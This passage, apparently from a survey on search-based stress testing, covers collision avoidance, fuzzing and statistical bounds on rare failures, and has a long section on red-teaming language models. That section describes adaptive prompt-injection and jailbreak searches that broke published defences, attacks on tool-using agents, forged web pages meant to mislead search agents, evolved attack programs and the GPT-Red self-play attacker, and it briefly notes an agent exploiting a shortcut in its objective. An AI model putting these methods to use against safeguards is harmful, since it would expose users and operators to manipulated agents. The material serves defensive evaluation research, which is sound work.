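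where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of the manoeuvres at step t given the situation, d is the closest distance between the aircraft, and R is a fixed reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. The term −d favours closer passes, and a large enough R makes any near-collision beat any miss.

To choose the next seed, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of the flights tried so far. At each point in the tree, it picks the seed with the highest value of

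Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score of flights that continued with that seed, N is the number of visits to the point and n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there. The second term favours neglected seeds, and c sets its weight. The program adds a new seed only while the number at that point is below 0.5 × N^0.85. After 100 visits, a point has about 25 seeds, so the program has tried each about four times on average. Without such a limit, it would keep drawing new seeds and never learn which ones were good.

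Once a flight leaves the search tree, the program finishes it with random seeds. Direct Monte Carlo, the random baseline, uses random seeds from the first second. The two methods differ only in the tree, so comparing them isolates its effect.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters. They grouped the results by hand.

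In several encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude just after an alert. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one case, ACAS X instructed one aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot responded, it was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay in responding to the reversal left too little time, and the near-collision happened 36 seconds into the flight.

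In another encounter, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. The researchers judged this combination very rare in practice.

Another group of failures depended on pilots doing the opposite of their instructions during the delay before obeying them. Pilots don't normally fly like this, but the statistical model allowed it because, until the delay ended, simulated pilots flew as if there had been no alert. The search finds the most likely failure under the model p, so a person who knows how pilots behave still has to review the results.

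*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the same method, found that tree search was significantly better than direct Monte Carlo both at finding near-collisions and at finding likely ones.

Ordinary simulation results give a rough idea of how hard the task is for random sampling. Lee and colleagues cite a set of nearly six million encounters in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 5,700. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters, as many flights as the 100 tree searches used, would contain about 35 near-collisions. The comparison is indirect because the tree searches used a different version and different starting positions, but it suggests that random sampling can find near-collisions if it may also draw new starting positions. Tree search has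 the advantage on the narrower question of how a particular encounter would most plausibly go wrong.

The researchers also adapted the method to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. The program runs both systems on the same seeds, rewarding a near-collision under ACAS X and penalising one under TCAS. Searching for ACAS X failures and replaying them with TCAS would be simpler, but the search might use its whole budget on encounters in which both systems fail.

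### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied reinforcement learning agents that failed too rarely for random testing to catch. In some cases, random testing missed the failures even with as much computation as the training had used. The agents succeeded in nearly every test, so the results also provided almost no information to guide a search.

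The researchers trained a neural network on failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed often. The network learned to predict the likelihood of failure from the starting conditions. They then tested the finished agent from the starting conditions with the highest predicted risk. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes or hours instead of days.

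The predictor replaces a pass/fail result with a graded score, so the search can rank situations that would otherwise all count as passes. It only chooses the tests, and a run of the real agent confirms each failure, so a bad prediction wastes a run but doesn't get counted as a successful attack. The method depends on the finished agent failing in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed. Those earlier failures would not reveal a weakness that appeared only late in training. The agents in these experiments are now old, but the idea applies wherever a developer has kept earlier versions of a system.

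### What separates the wins from the ties

A search can improve more on random sampling when failures are rarer. If 36% of random candidates fail, as with the water tank, a search can find at most 2.8 times as many failures as random sampling with the same number of evaluations. If one in 300 fails, the limit is 300 times. The table shows the ratio of failures found by search to failures found by random sampling, with the same number of evaluations for each.

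| Test | Random candidates that failed | Search failures per random failure |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank, CMA-ES | 36% | 0.6 |
| CORTEX-AVD, genetic | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| First earlier driving study, genetic | 3.7% | 3.6 |
| Second earlier driving study, genetic | 3.7% | 8.3 |
| Cruise control, CMA-ES | 0.3% | 5 |

The trend is suggestive at best, because the systems and scores differ, CMA-ES was used to find small changes rather than many failures, and the last row is based on six failures in total.

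Search has an advantage over random sampling in finding rare failures only if the score rises as candidates get closer to a failure. The score did not rise this way on the plateau branches in Java code or at the edge of the cart and pole's safe region.

The budget also has to extend past the early generations, when a search is still close to random sampling. CORTEX-AVD gained most of its lead after 2,000 simulations per scenario. With two parameters and Hansen's default of six candidates per generation, 100 samples would be enough for only 16 generations of CMA-ES.

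The better method can also depend on what the tester wants. Random sampling was better for collecting many failing settings for the water tank, while CMA-ES was better at finding the smallest failing change. Testing a few hundred random candidates is enough to choose between random sampling and search. If several per cent of them fail and the tester only needs examples, more random sampling will find them with little effort. If none fail but their scores vary, or if the tester needs the worst, smallest or likeliest failure, search is the better use of the remaining tests.

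## Testing language models and AI agents

When the system under test is a language model or an AI agent, a candidate is usually text, such as a user's request or an email that the agent will read. Text has no natural small step or measure of distance, so even an attacker who has the model's weights gets limited help from gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise an ending of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

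Many recent searches therefore have a language model write the mutations, guided by the system's replies as well as the scores.

A pass/fail score would not separate near misses from other failures, so the search could not build on them. Nasr and colleagues instead had a second language model read each reply and rate the attempt from 1 to 10. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because attackers can exploit a judge model's mistakes.

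The same attack can also produce a different result each time. Suppose an instruction hidden in an email makes the shop's customer-service agent issue a false refund in one run out of five. A single test run misses the problem 80% of the time, while five runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching it at least once. One tester could therefore report a success rate of 20% and another 67% for the same attack on the same agent. Published rates may count single attempts, attacks with several tries each, or tasks on which any attack ever worked, so a reader has to check which before comparing them.

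### Adaptive tests of twelve defences

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of published attacks, but an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it.

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences this way. Some of the defences aim to stop prompt injections. Others aim to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives harmful help it should refuse. All the attacks followed one loop:

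1. Propose new candidates.
2. Score them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the attacker, for example by changing its stored examples or its weights, and return to step 1.

Gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers all fit this description. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used evolutionary search and human testers on eight defences and reinforcement learning on the other four. They also used a gradient attack on one of those four.

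In the evolutionary search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates per round after reading earlier attempts, their ratings and the system's replies. A MAP-Elites archive sorted the candidates by length and diversity. A simpler evolutionary algorithm with a single pool did worse in a few settings, but the researchers doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. Each search could use up to 800 queries, but most stopped improving after 100 to 200.

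The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. In each cell, the first figure is for AgentDojo's fixed attack template and the second is for the search.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
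|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

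Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences are separate filters that look for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injections.

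Spotlighting cut successful attacks on Meta SecAlign from 5% to 1% when tested with the fixed template, but it did not help against the search, where the rate was 96% without it and 99% with it. Against both Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the search succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios on three of the four models tested (the fourth, not in the table, is the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B).

The exception was GPT-5 Mini, on which the fixed template never worked, with or without a defence. The static test therefore couldn't distinguish one defence from another, but the search could. Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompts gave no improvement over an undefended model, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, so Spotlighting did make this model harder to attack, at least within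 800 queries.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on most models, partly by blocking legitimate work. With Gemini, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Reinforcement learning broke the remaining defences about as thoroughly. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and on all of them against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, another model trained to resist injections. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input has distracted the model from a secret test task, the attacker made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy. Most success rates across the 12 defences exceeded 90%, although the developers had mostly reported rates near zero.

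The gap between the static and adaptive columns has several causes. The template is one fixed text, while the search had up to 800 tries, a strong model writing them, and feedback after each one. Some of the gain would probably have come from 800 independent tries by the same model. This matters a great deal when judging evolutionary search, but hardly at all when judging a defence, since a real attacker can also try again.

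The researchers left out one kind of defence, the "plan-then-execute" system, because their attack could not work against it in most of the chosen scenarios. In such a system, the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in that text can add a call. But the agent also can't handle tasks whose next step depends on what it reads.

### Search against repeated attempts

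*T-MAP* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to isolating the value of evolution. The attacker was a user asking an agent running on GPT-5-mini to do something harmful. Across five environments, the agent could run code, send Slack messages, use Gmail, browse the web or edit files. An attack counted as realised only if the agent completed the harmful task with its tools.

The search used a quality-diversity archive with 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack. Each method in the table generated 300 prompts per environment. The rates are shares of the 64 cells, averaged over the five environments.

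| Method | Basis for each new prompt | Refused | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | None, each prompt is independent | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refinement | The last attempt in the same cell | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Standard evolution | A successful prompt from another cell | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | The same, plus records of the agent's tool calls | 12.5% | 57.8% |

Borrowing from other cells helped much more than refining a cell's own failed attacks. However, it mainly reduced refusals, and an agent that agrees to a task can still fail at it. In the web-browsing environment, standard evolution cut refusals from 91% to 41%, but only 3.1% of its attacks were realised, the same share as with repeated attempts.

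T-MAP therefore uses the sequence of tool calls in two ways. A language model compares the record of a successful attack with that of a failed one and notes what made the difference. The program also keeps a graph with an arrow from each tool to the next one called, and records how often each step worked and why it failed. The mutating model uses both to write new prompts. In a separate set of averages, removing the graph lowered realised attacks from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share that ended in tool errors. Removing the comparison instead lowered realised attacks to 49.8%.

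Three hundred prompts over 64 cells is fewer than five per cell, so repeated attempts had little chance to succeed by luck. How many more would they need? If every cell were equally hard, each block of 300 prompts would leave 90% of the unsolved cells unsolved. Reaching 57.8% would take n blocks, where

0.9ⁿ = 1 − 0.578, so n ≈ 8.

Repeated attempts would therefore need about eight times as many prompts, and probably more, because attacks succeed in the easy cells first. The comparison also counts only prompts, but T-MAP makes extra calls to a language model to analyse each run, and a tester would have to include their cost.

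The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the attacks and judged them. Its ratings of 96 runs correlated at 0.83 with human annotators' ratings, so shared blind spots are unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, the simulated environments lacked permission checks and user confirmation requests, which would stop some of these attacks in practice.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in one experiment in *GPT-Red*, though not of an evolutionary algorithm. They had a fixed language model write N attacks either independently or one after another, seeing the result of each before writing the next. Both methods improved with more queries, but writing the attacks in sequence succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Since both methods used the same model and the same number of queries, the difference came from feedback.

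Some of the published evidence is much weaker. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) compared a full evolutionary system with versions that could only explore a library of known prompts or only mutate prompts. The average severity scores were 80 for the full system, 43 for exploration and 55 for mutation, and the researchers concluded that the combination matters. But each average covers ten steps of a single run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, the mutator and the judge. The average is also the wrong measure when the goal is to find the worst case. The full system and exploration alone both found attacks with the maximum score of 100, while the best score for mutation alone was 80.

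### Forged pages for search agents

A search agent answers questions by searching the web, so an attacker can mislead it with a forged page. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves strategies for writing such pages. Each candidate describes in plain language a way to deceive the agent, and the population holds at most ten. A language model compares runs where a strategy worked with runs where it failed, then writes an improved version. If the new strategy works on the same kinds of question as an existing one, it has to beat its parent to enter the population.

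The researchers targeted five models, including Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1, and tested each on 100 questions from each of three sets. The search ran for three rounds after creating its initial strategies. In each round, the researchers also updated the agent's instructions with descriptions of the strategies found so far.

In the first round, before the agents had any such warning, the evolved attack succeeded on 74.6% of questions on average, compared with 55.7% for AuthChain, the better of two fixed methods. An attack counted as successful if it made the agent accept the forged evidence or left it unable to answer. The evolved attack was better at stopping agents from answering (48% of questions, compared with 5% for AuthChain) but much worse at making them accept the forged evidence (27%, compared with 51%).

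Once the agents had descriptions of the current strategies, the evolved attack's success rate fell to 61.8% and AuthChain's to 37.5%. Further evolution recovered 2.4 points in the second round. After another update to the defence, it recovered 4.7 points in the third.

In an ablation, most of the gain over AuthChain on Qwen3-Max came from having a language model study the agent's behaviour once and write ten strategies, before any evolution. Qwen3-Max answered 92% of one question set correctly without an attack, 49% under AuthChain and 23% under these initial strategies. One round of evolution lowered accuracy to 20%, a difference of three questions. Evolution helped more against the weaker Qwen-Turbo, lowering accuracy from 38% with the initial strategies to 28% after one round. Without the comparison of successes and failures, mutation did no better than the initial strategies on two of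 the four combinations tested.

### Evolving the attacker

In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) evolve complete programs for attacking language models, rather than individual attacks, and score each program by its attack success rate. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several new programs based on the code and results of earlier ones. The researchers try these on a small set of harmful requests, test the best one fully and add it to the archive. Because every evaluation is a whole red-teaming exercise, the search can run for only a few generations.

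The best programs took only six generations to find on Llama 2 7B, four on Llama 3 8B and two on Qwen3 8B. The table compares them with the best human-designed method for each target.

| Target | Evolved program | Best hand-designed method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 83% |

The rates come from the same judge that guided the evolution, so they need a separate check. A second judge, which grades the quality of the harmful answers, gave the evolved programs averages of 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85 out of 1. These scores are far below the headline rates but well above the 0.12 and 0.23 it gave the strongest rival on the two Llama models. Human annotators also reviewed 200 answers, and the original judge had counted as successes a quarter of the ones they considered failures.

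The programs also worked on commercial models that the search had never queried, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 60%, below the 68% of the rival method X-Teaming. The figures for rival methods come from another paper, so the budgets may differ. Yuan and colleagues set the targets' temperature to 0 during the search, which removes most of the noise from the scores but can hide attacks that work only occasionally at ordinary settings.

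The search depended heavily on its initial programs. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two from the archive, the results stopped improving after the second generation. GPT-5 also kept returning to methods from the research literature. All ten generations of programs for Llama 2 used attack templates and contained a genetic algorithm of their own.

*Claudini* (2026) describes a similar approach to gradient attacks, in which AI agents rewrote the search algorithm itself. In the cleanest of its experiments, the algorithm had to find 15 tokens of input that would make a model produce ten tokens chosen at random. Random targets have no meaning, so an algorithm can't do well by learning the quirks of one kind of request. The score to minimise was the loss

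L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where x is the input, tᵢ is the i-th target token and p is the probability that the model gives it. The loss falls towards zero as the model becomes certain to produce the target. Every algorithm had the same computing budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

The agents started with 33 published algorithms and their results. For comparison, the researchers ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, on 25 of these algorithms for 100 trials each. Claude Opus 4.6 had 100 experiments in all, and its sixth beat the best result from Optuna's 2,500 trials. The table shows average losses on the model Qwen2.5-7B.

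| Source of the algorithm | Loss on development targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published algorithm | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Optuna's settings overfitted. As the trials went on, the loss on the development targets kept falling while the loss on new targets levelled off, which is another case of the winner's curse. The algorithms from the GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 agents overfitted even more than the one Optuna tuned, and GLM-5.1's ended up worse than Optuna's on new targets.

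GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut within eight attempts. The input was longer than the target, so the algorithm could include the target in its starting input, which encourages the model to repeat it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of all. The researchers excluded the shortcut because they wanted better search algorithms, but it would have been useful to a tester who only needed the output.

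Most of Claude's progress came from combining published algorithms and tuning the result. When the agents began with only GCG and internet access, Claude's best development loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. As with AgenticRed, testers should start such a search with the best known attacks.

### An attacker trained by self-play

Evolutionary search usually starts from scratch for each new system, but GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, learned from a very large number of earlier attacks. Wallace and colleagues used self-play to train the attacker and several defending models at the same time, a form of coevolution in which reinforcement learning replaces mutation and selection. The attacker earned a reward for a valid successful attack, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

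The attacker could change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and attacks that broke these rules earned no reward. The attacker could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Early experiments with a single defender often produced an attacker that relied on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to probe each defender first.

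Training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which is more than most testers have available. The benefit was clearest on hard problems. In a test with ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without this training had three runs each. They made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

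OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in an unfamiliar set of scenarios, less than 4% of attempts succeeded. A different attacker might do better, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red's methods. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89% when OpenAI tested it on attacks and types of task held out of training.

Wallace and colleagues don't compare GPT-Red with an evolutionary search on equal terms. A trained attacker makes the most sense for a developer who will test many similar systems. An evolutionary search needs no training run, so a developer testing a single unusual system can start the same day.

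### People against machines

Researchers disagree about whether people or programs are better at red-teaming language models. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, people broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. On Crucible, a public website of hacking puzzles, users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

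The two studies count people differently. In the competition, a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each one. The search ran once per scenario, with no restarts. If it had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three independent runs would break 97% of them, though it might never break some scenarios however many times it ran. The results are much closer when the search is compared with individual participants. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

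On Crucible, the unit was one user working on one puzzle, so the 47.6% describes a typical visitor. Many visitors made little effort, and the average manual session had eight attempts, compared with 472.5 for an automated one. The sorting method widened the gap, because an initial rule labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gave up after three prompts therefore counted as a failure of manual testing.

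"Automated" also means something different in the competition than on Crucible. The search in the competition ran without human help. On Crucible, a person chose the approach and wrote a script, and Mulla and colleagues counted any use of a script as automated. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 also included manual sessions. Users who automated everything solved 76.9% of their puzzles, and those who mixed the two methods solved 63.1%. People may have mixed methods because the puzzle was hard, so this gap doesn't show that manual work lowered the success rate. Users who can write such scripts may also be more skilled, and the study didn't assign methods at random.

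Most of the puzzles had a fixed goal, such as extracting a secret string, so a user could write a script to send hundreds of variations and check each reply. In one successful session, the 614th request solved the puzzle. The competition's scenarios, by contrast, involved agents with defences and tools, where a new idea could help more than another hundred variations.

The results are therefore compatible. A large, well-paid crowd found attacks that one run of a program missed, and an ordinary user did better with a script than without one. The programs have also improved since both studies. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human entrants on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.5, allowed one attempt without access to the target, roughly matched the entrants' average success rate, and GPT-Red's rate was far higher.

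In that test, someone else had chosen the scenario, the attacker's goal and where the malicious text would go. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. That suggests dividing the work so that people look for new ways into a system and a program searches each one for the most damaging attack.

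## What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose the shop's owner runs 100,000 test orders in an evolutionary search, and the shop makes a profit on every one. This could mean that no sequence of codes loses money. It could also mean that the search stopped too early, got stuck on a local optimum or followed a misleading score. Or the losing sequence could lie outside the attack space, or the test checkout could behave differently from the real one. A tester can check for each of these problems separately.

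| Explanation | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The budget was too small | Plot the best score against the number of evaluations | The curve is still rising at the end |
| The search got stuck | Restart it, then try a second algorithm | Runs end at different scores |
| The score misled the search | Use another score, or sample at random | Failures appear that the search missed |
| The attack lies outside the attack space | Widen the space | The best score jumps |
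| The simulator is wrong | Replay candidates on another simulator | Verdicts change |
| No attack exists | Plant weaknesses and search for them, or attempt a proof | The search misses the planted weaknesses |

### Testing the search itself

The search has already recorded the data needed to plot the curve of best scores. Engineers who fuzz software use a similar measure to decide when to stop. Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme give the example of ending a run when it reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. If the shop's best score climbs to −2 in the first 20,000 orders and stays there, either every sequence leaves at least £2 of profit or the search is stuck.

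Many restarts can help to tell these apart. After ten empty runs, the chance that a single run finds a failure could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and it takes 29 empty runs to bring that limit below 10%. If the algorithm can never reach the failure, restarts won't reveal the problem, but a different algorithm might, as in Song and colleagues' benchmark of control systems.

Some failures escape because of how the tester set up the search, and more computing time won't reveal them. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives two examples. A fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives an outsider extra privileges but fail to recognise it without a check written for that purpose. And a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low.

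Planting faults tests the whole setup at once. The shop's programmers could add ten faults to a copy of the checkout and run the same search on it with the same budget. If the search finds all ten, it probably finds at least 74% of similar faults. This estimate may not apply to less obvious faults, because people tend to plant ones they can easily imagine. It helps to plant faults of increasing difficulty, such as one that needs two codes, one that needs four, and one that needs six in an exact order. If the search finds the first two and misses the third, the owner knows roughly how complicated a fault has to be for the search to miss it.

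### Eighteen steps in ten dimensions

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a search that would fail several of these checks. The program compared three ways of supplying a simulated economy with 150 sectors and 140 firms: a central planner, a market in which firms respond to prices, and a "meta-market" with smoother prices and more hedging. It scored each by its welfare loss, a weighted sum of 11 harms such as unmet essential demand, inequality and rights violations. The planner had the lowest average loss in all 15 ordinary test worlds.

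An automated adversary then searched for conditions in which the planner did worse than the meta-market, and found none. It could set ten numbers between 0 and 1, including the noise in the planner's data, the severity of attacks on logistics, and the pressure towards corruption. In each of five kinds of world, it started from one random setting and took 18 steps, changing the numbers at random and mostly keeping the changes that hurt the planner more. The closest case was a world with supply shortages, where the planner's average loss was 0.237 and the meta-market's was 0.318. With the weights least favourable to the planner, its loss reached 96% of the meta-market's.

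The search covered little of the space. Dividing each of the ten ranges into a low half and a high half gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. Eighteen points can fall in at most 18 of them, or less than 2%, with only one point in each. If the planner failed only in a single cell, 18 random points would have about a 2% chance of hitting it.

The budget could easily have been larger. The entire benchmark, including the adversary's 90 steps, ran in under seven seconds, so an hour would have been enough for more than 45,000 attacks.

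The adversary's score included a large bonus for making the planner violate people's rights, but the model always set the planner's violations to zero, so no attack could earn the bonus, even with a larger search budget. The adversary also could not change some of the planner's biggest advantages with the ten numbers it controlled. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm and no firm could enter them, while the planner supplied every sector.

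The program labelled its result "ADAPTIVE_RED_TEAM_CANNOT_BREAK_SYSTEM". Fernández Salguero thinks this label is stronger than the evidence supports and proposes "NO_REVERSAL_FOUND_UNDER_SEARCH_BUDGET" instead. He recommends using several algorithms with restarts and searching for single disasters, such as one severe shortage, as well as for high average loss. He also recommends varying the random seeds as part of the attack, having an independent team design some of the test worlds, and proving bounds for small parts of the model.

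### What random sampling can promise

Random sampling can put a number on what an empty result leaves open. If failures have probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss them is, as before, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. With 10,000 clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0003. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

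The same reasoning works when some tests fail. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) describe the general form in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. The upper limit is the largest failure probability that would still produce the observed number of failures or fewer at least 5% of the time. One failure in 10,000 tests gives a limit of about 0.00047.

Fernández Salguero also tested the planner in 100 randomly generated worlds, with the ten numbers drawn from their full range, and the planner won in all of them. By the 3/n rule, it loses in at most about 3% of worlds drawn this way. The adversary's 90 steps don't provide a similar bound, although they came closer to a reversal. The planner's loss reached 96% of the meta-market's in the search but never exceeded 91% in the random worlds.

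The 3/n rule fails for a search because the search chooses each candidate using earlier results. Suppose an evolutionary search settles on one harmless sequence of codes after 500 orders and spends the other 9,500 on close variants of it. Those 9,500 orders are almost the same test repeated, so counting all 10,000 would greatly overstate the evidence. A good search might instead be more likely than random sampling to find a failure, so finding none would be stronger evidence, but the rule gives the same bound in both cases.

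Even a valid bound gives little assurance against an attacker who chooses the input. If the owner draws 10,000 sequences of codes uniformly and all are profitable, up to 0.03% of the 3 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences, or about 900 billion, could still lose money, and a fraudster needs only one. The bound is useful for losses that customers cause by accident, provided that the test orders resemble theirs.

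### Residual risk in fuzzing

Böhme's paper begins with a meeting at a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, and the company told him the decision was based mostly on experience.

The paper offers a way to estimate the residual risk, which is the probability that the next test input exposes a failure when none has done so yet. It borrows from ecology. A biologist who catches 1,000 insects and sees many species only once can expect the next insect to belong to a new species fairly often. If every species has turned up many times, new ones are probably rare. For software, a "species" might be a branch of the code or any other distinct behaviour. The estimate, named after Good and Turing, is

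f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n tests. Since a first failure would count as a new behaviour, the chance of any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a failure.

Suppose that in 100,000 random orders, 12 behaviours of the checkout appeared once and six appeared twice. The estimated chance that the next order shows something new is 12/100,000, or 0.00012. For a run without failures, the 3/n rule gives a lower limit, 0.00003. The ecological method is more useful for deciding whether to continue. A related formula estimates the number of unseen behaviours as

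f₁² / 2f₂ = 144 / 12 = 12,

where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Another 100,000 orders should reveal about eight of these 12 and cut the chance of a new behaviour on the next order to about 0.00004. The owner can weigh that against the cost of the orders.

These formulas are also less reliable for adaptive searches. *STADS*, the 2018 paper that introduced the framework, states that most of its methods assume the probability of each behaviour stays roughly constant during the run. Many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and mutate them, so a bug that was almost unreachable in the first hour may be much easier to reach in the tenth. An estimate based on the first hour therefore understates the risk. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) warns that an engineer who stops when the usual estimate looks low enough is "vastly misled" and may need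 a run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators that allow for this bias.

The estimate of remaining risk can also be too high. Code often runs in blocks, so one new input may reach 20 new lines together. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the usual estimate exaggerates the risk because it treats those lines as separate discoveries. An engineer who relies on that estimate may keep testing long after the run has stopped being useful.

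Böhme notes that the result covers only failures the fuzzer can generate and recognise, whichever estimator is used. It describes the risk from an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer and similar or fewer resources, so a more capable attacker may do better.

### Forecasting rare language-model failures

A language model may answer a dangerous question safely in every test and still have a small chance of answering it harmfully. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these small probabilities to predict how the model will behave when many more people use it. The tester measures the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each test query, then extrapolates from the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

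It relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. For many distributions, the highest value in a sample grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger. If p(n) is the probability for the worst of n queries, the method assumes that

−log p(n) = C × n^(−a),

and estimates the constants C and a from the ten highest scores.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If each further tenfold increase did the same, the exponent at a million queries would be 6 × 0.75³ ≈ 2.5. The worst of those queries would then produce the behaviour about three times in a thousand, although the tester might never have seen it happen.

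The 3/n rule can't make such a forecast because it uses only passes and failures. But the forecast requires stronger assumptions. It assumes that the pattern in the tail continues far beyond the data and that real users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who searches for bad queries breaks the second assumption, so the forecast is a guide only to ordinary use on a large scale. Because the method uses only ten values, another set of test queries could give a noticeably different forecast.

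### Methods that add guarantees

**Part-X** combines a search for failures with a map of where they may remain. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe how it works:

1. Treat the whole attack space as one box.
2. Run the system at some points in the box, and fit a Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, to the robustness scores.
3. If even a pessimistic prediction is above zero throughout the box, label the box safe. If even an optimistic one is below zero throughout, label it as violating the requirement.
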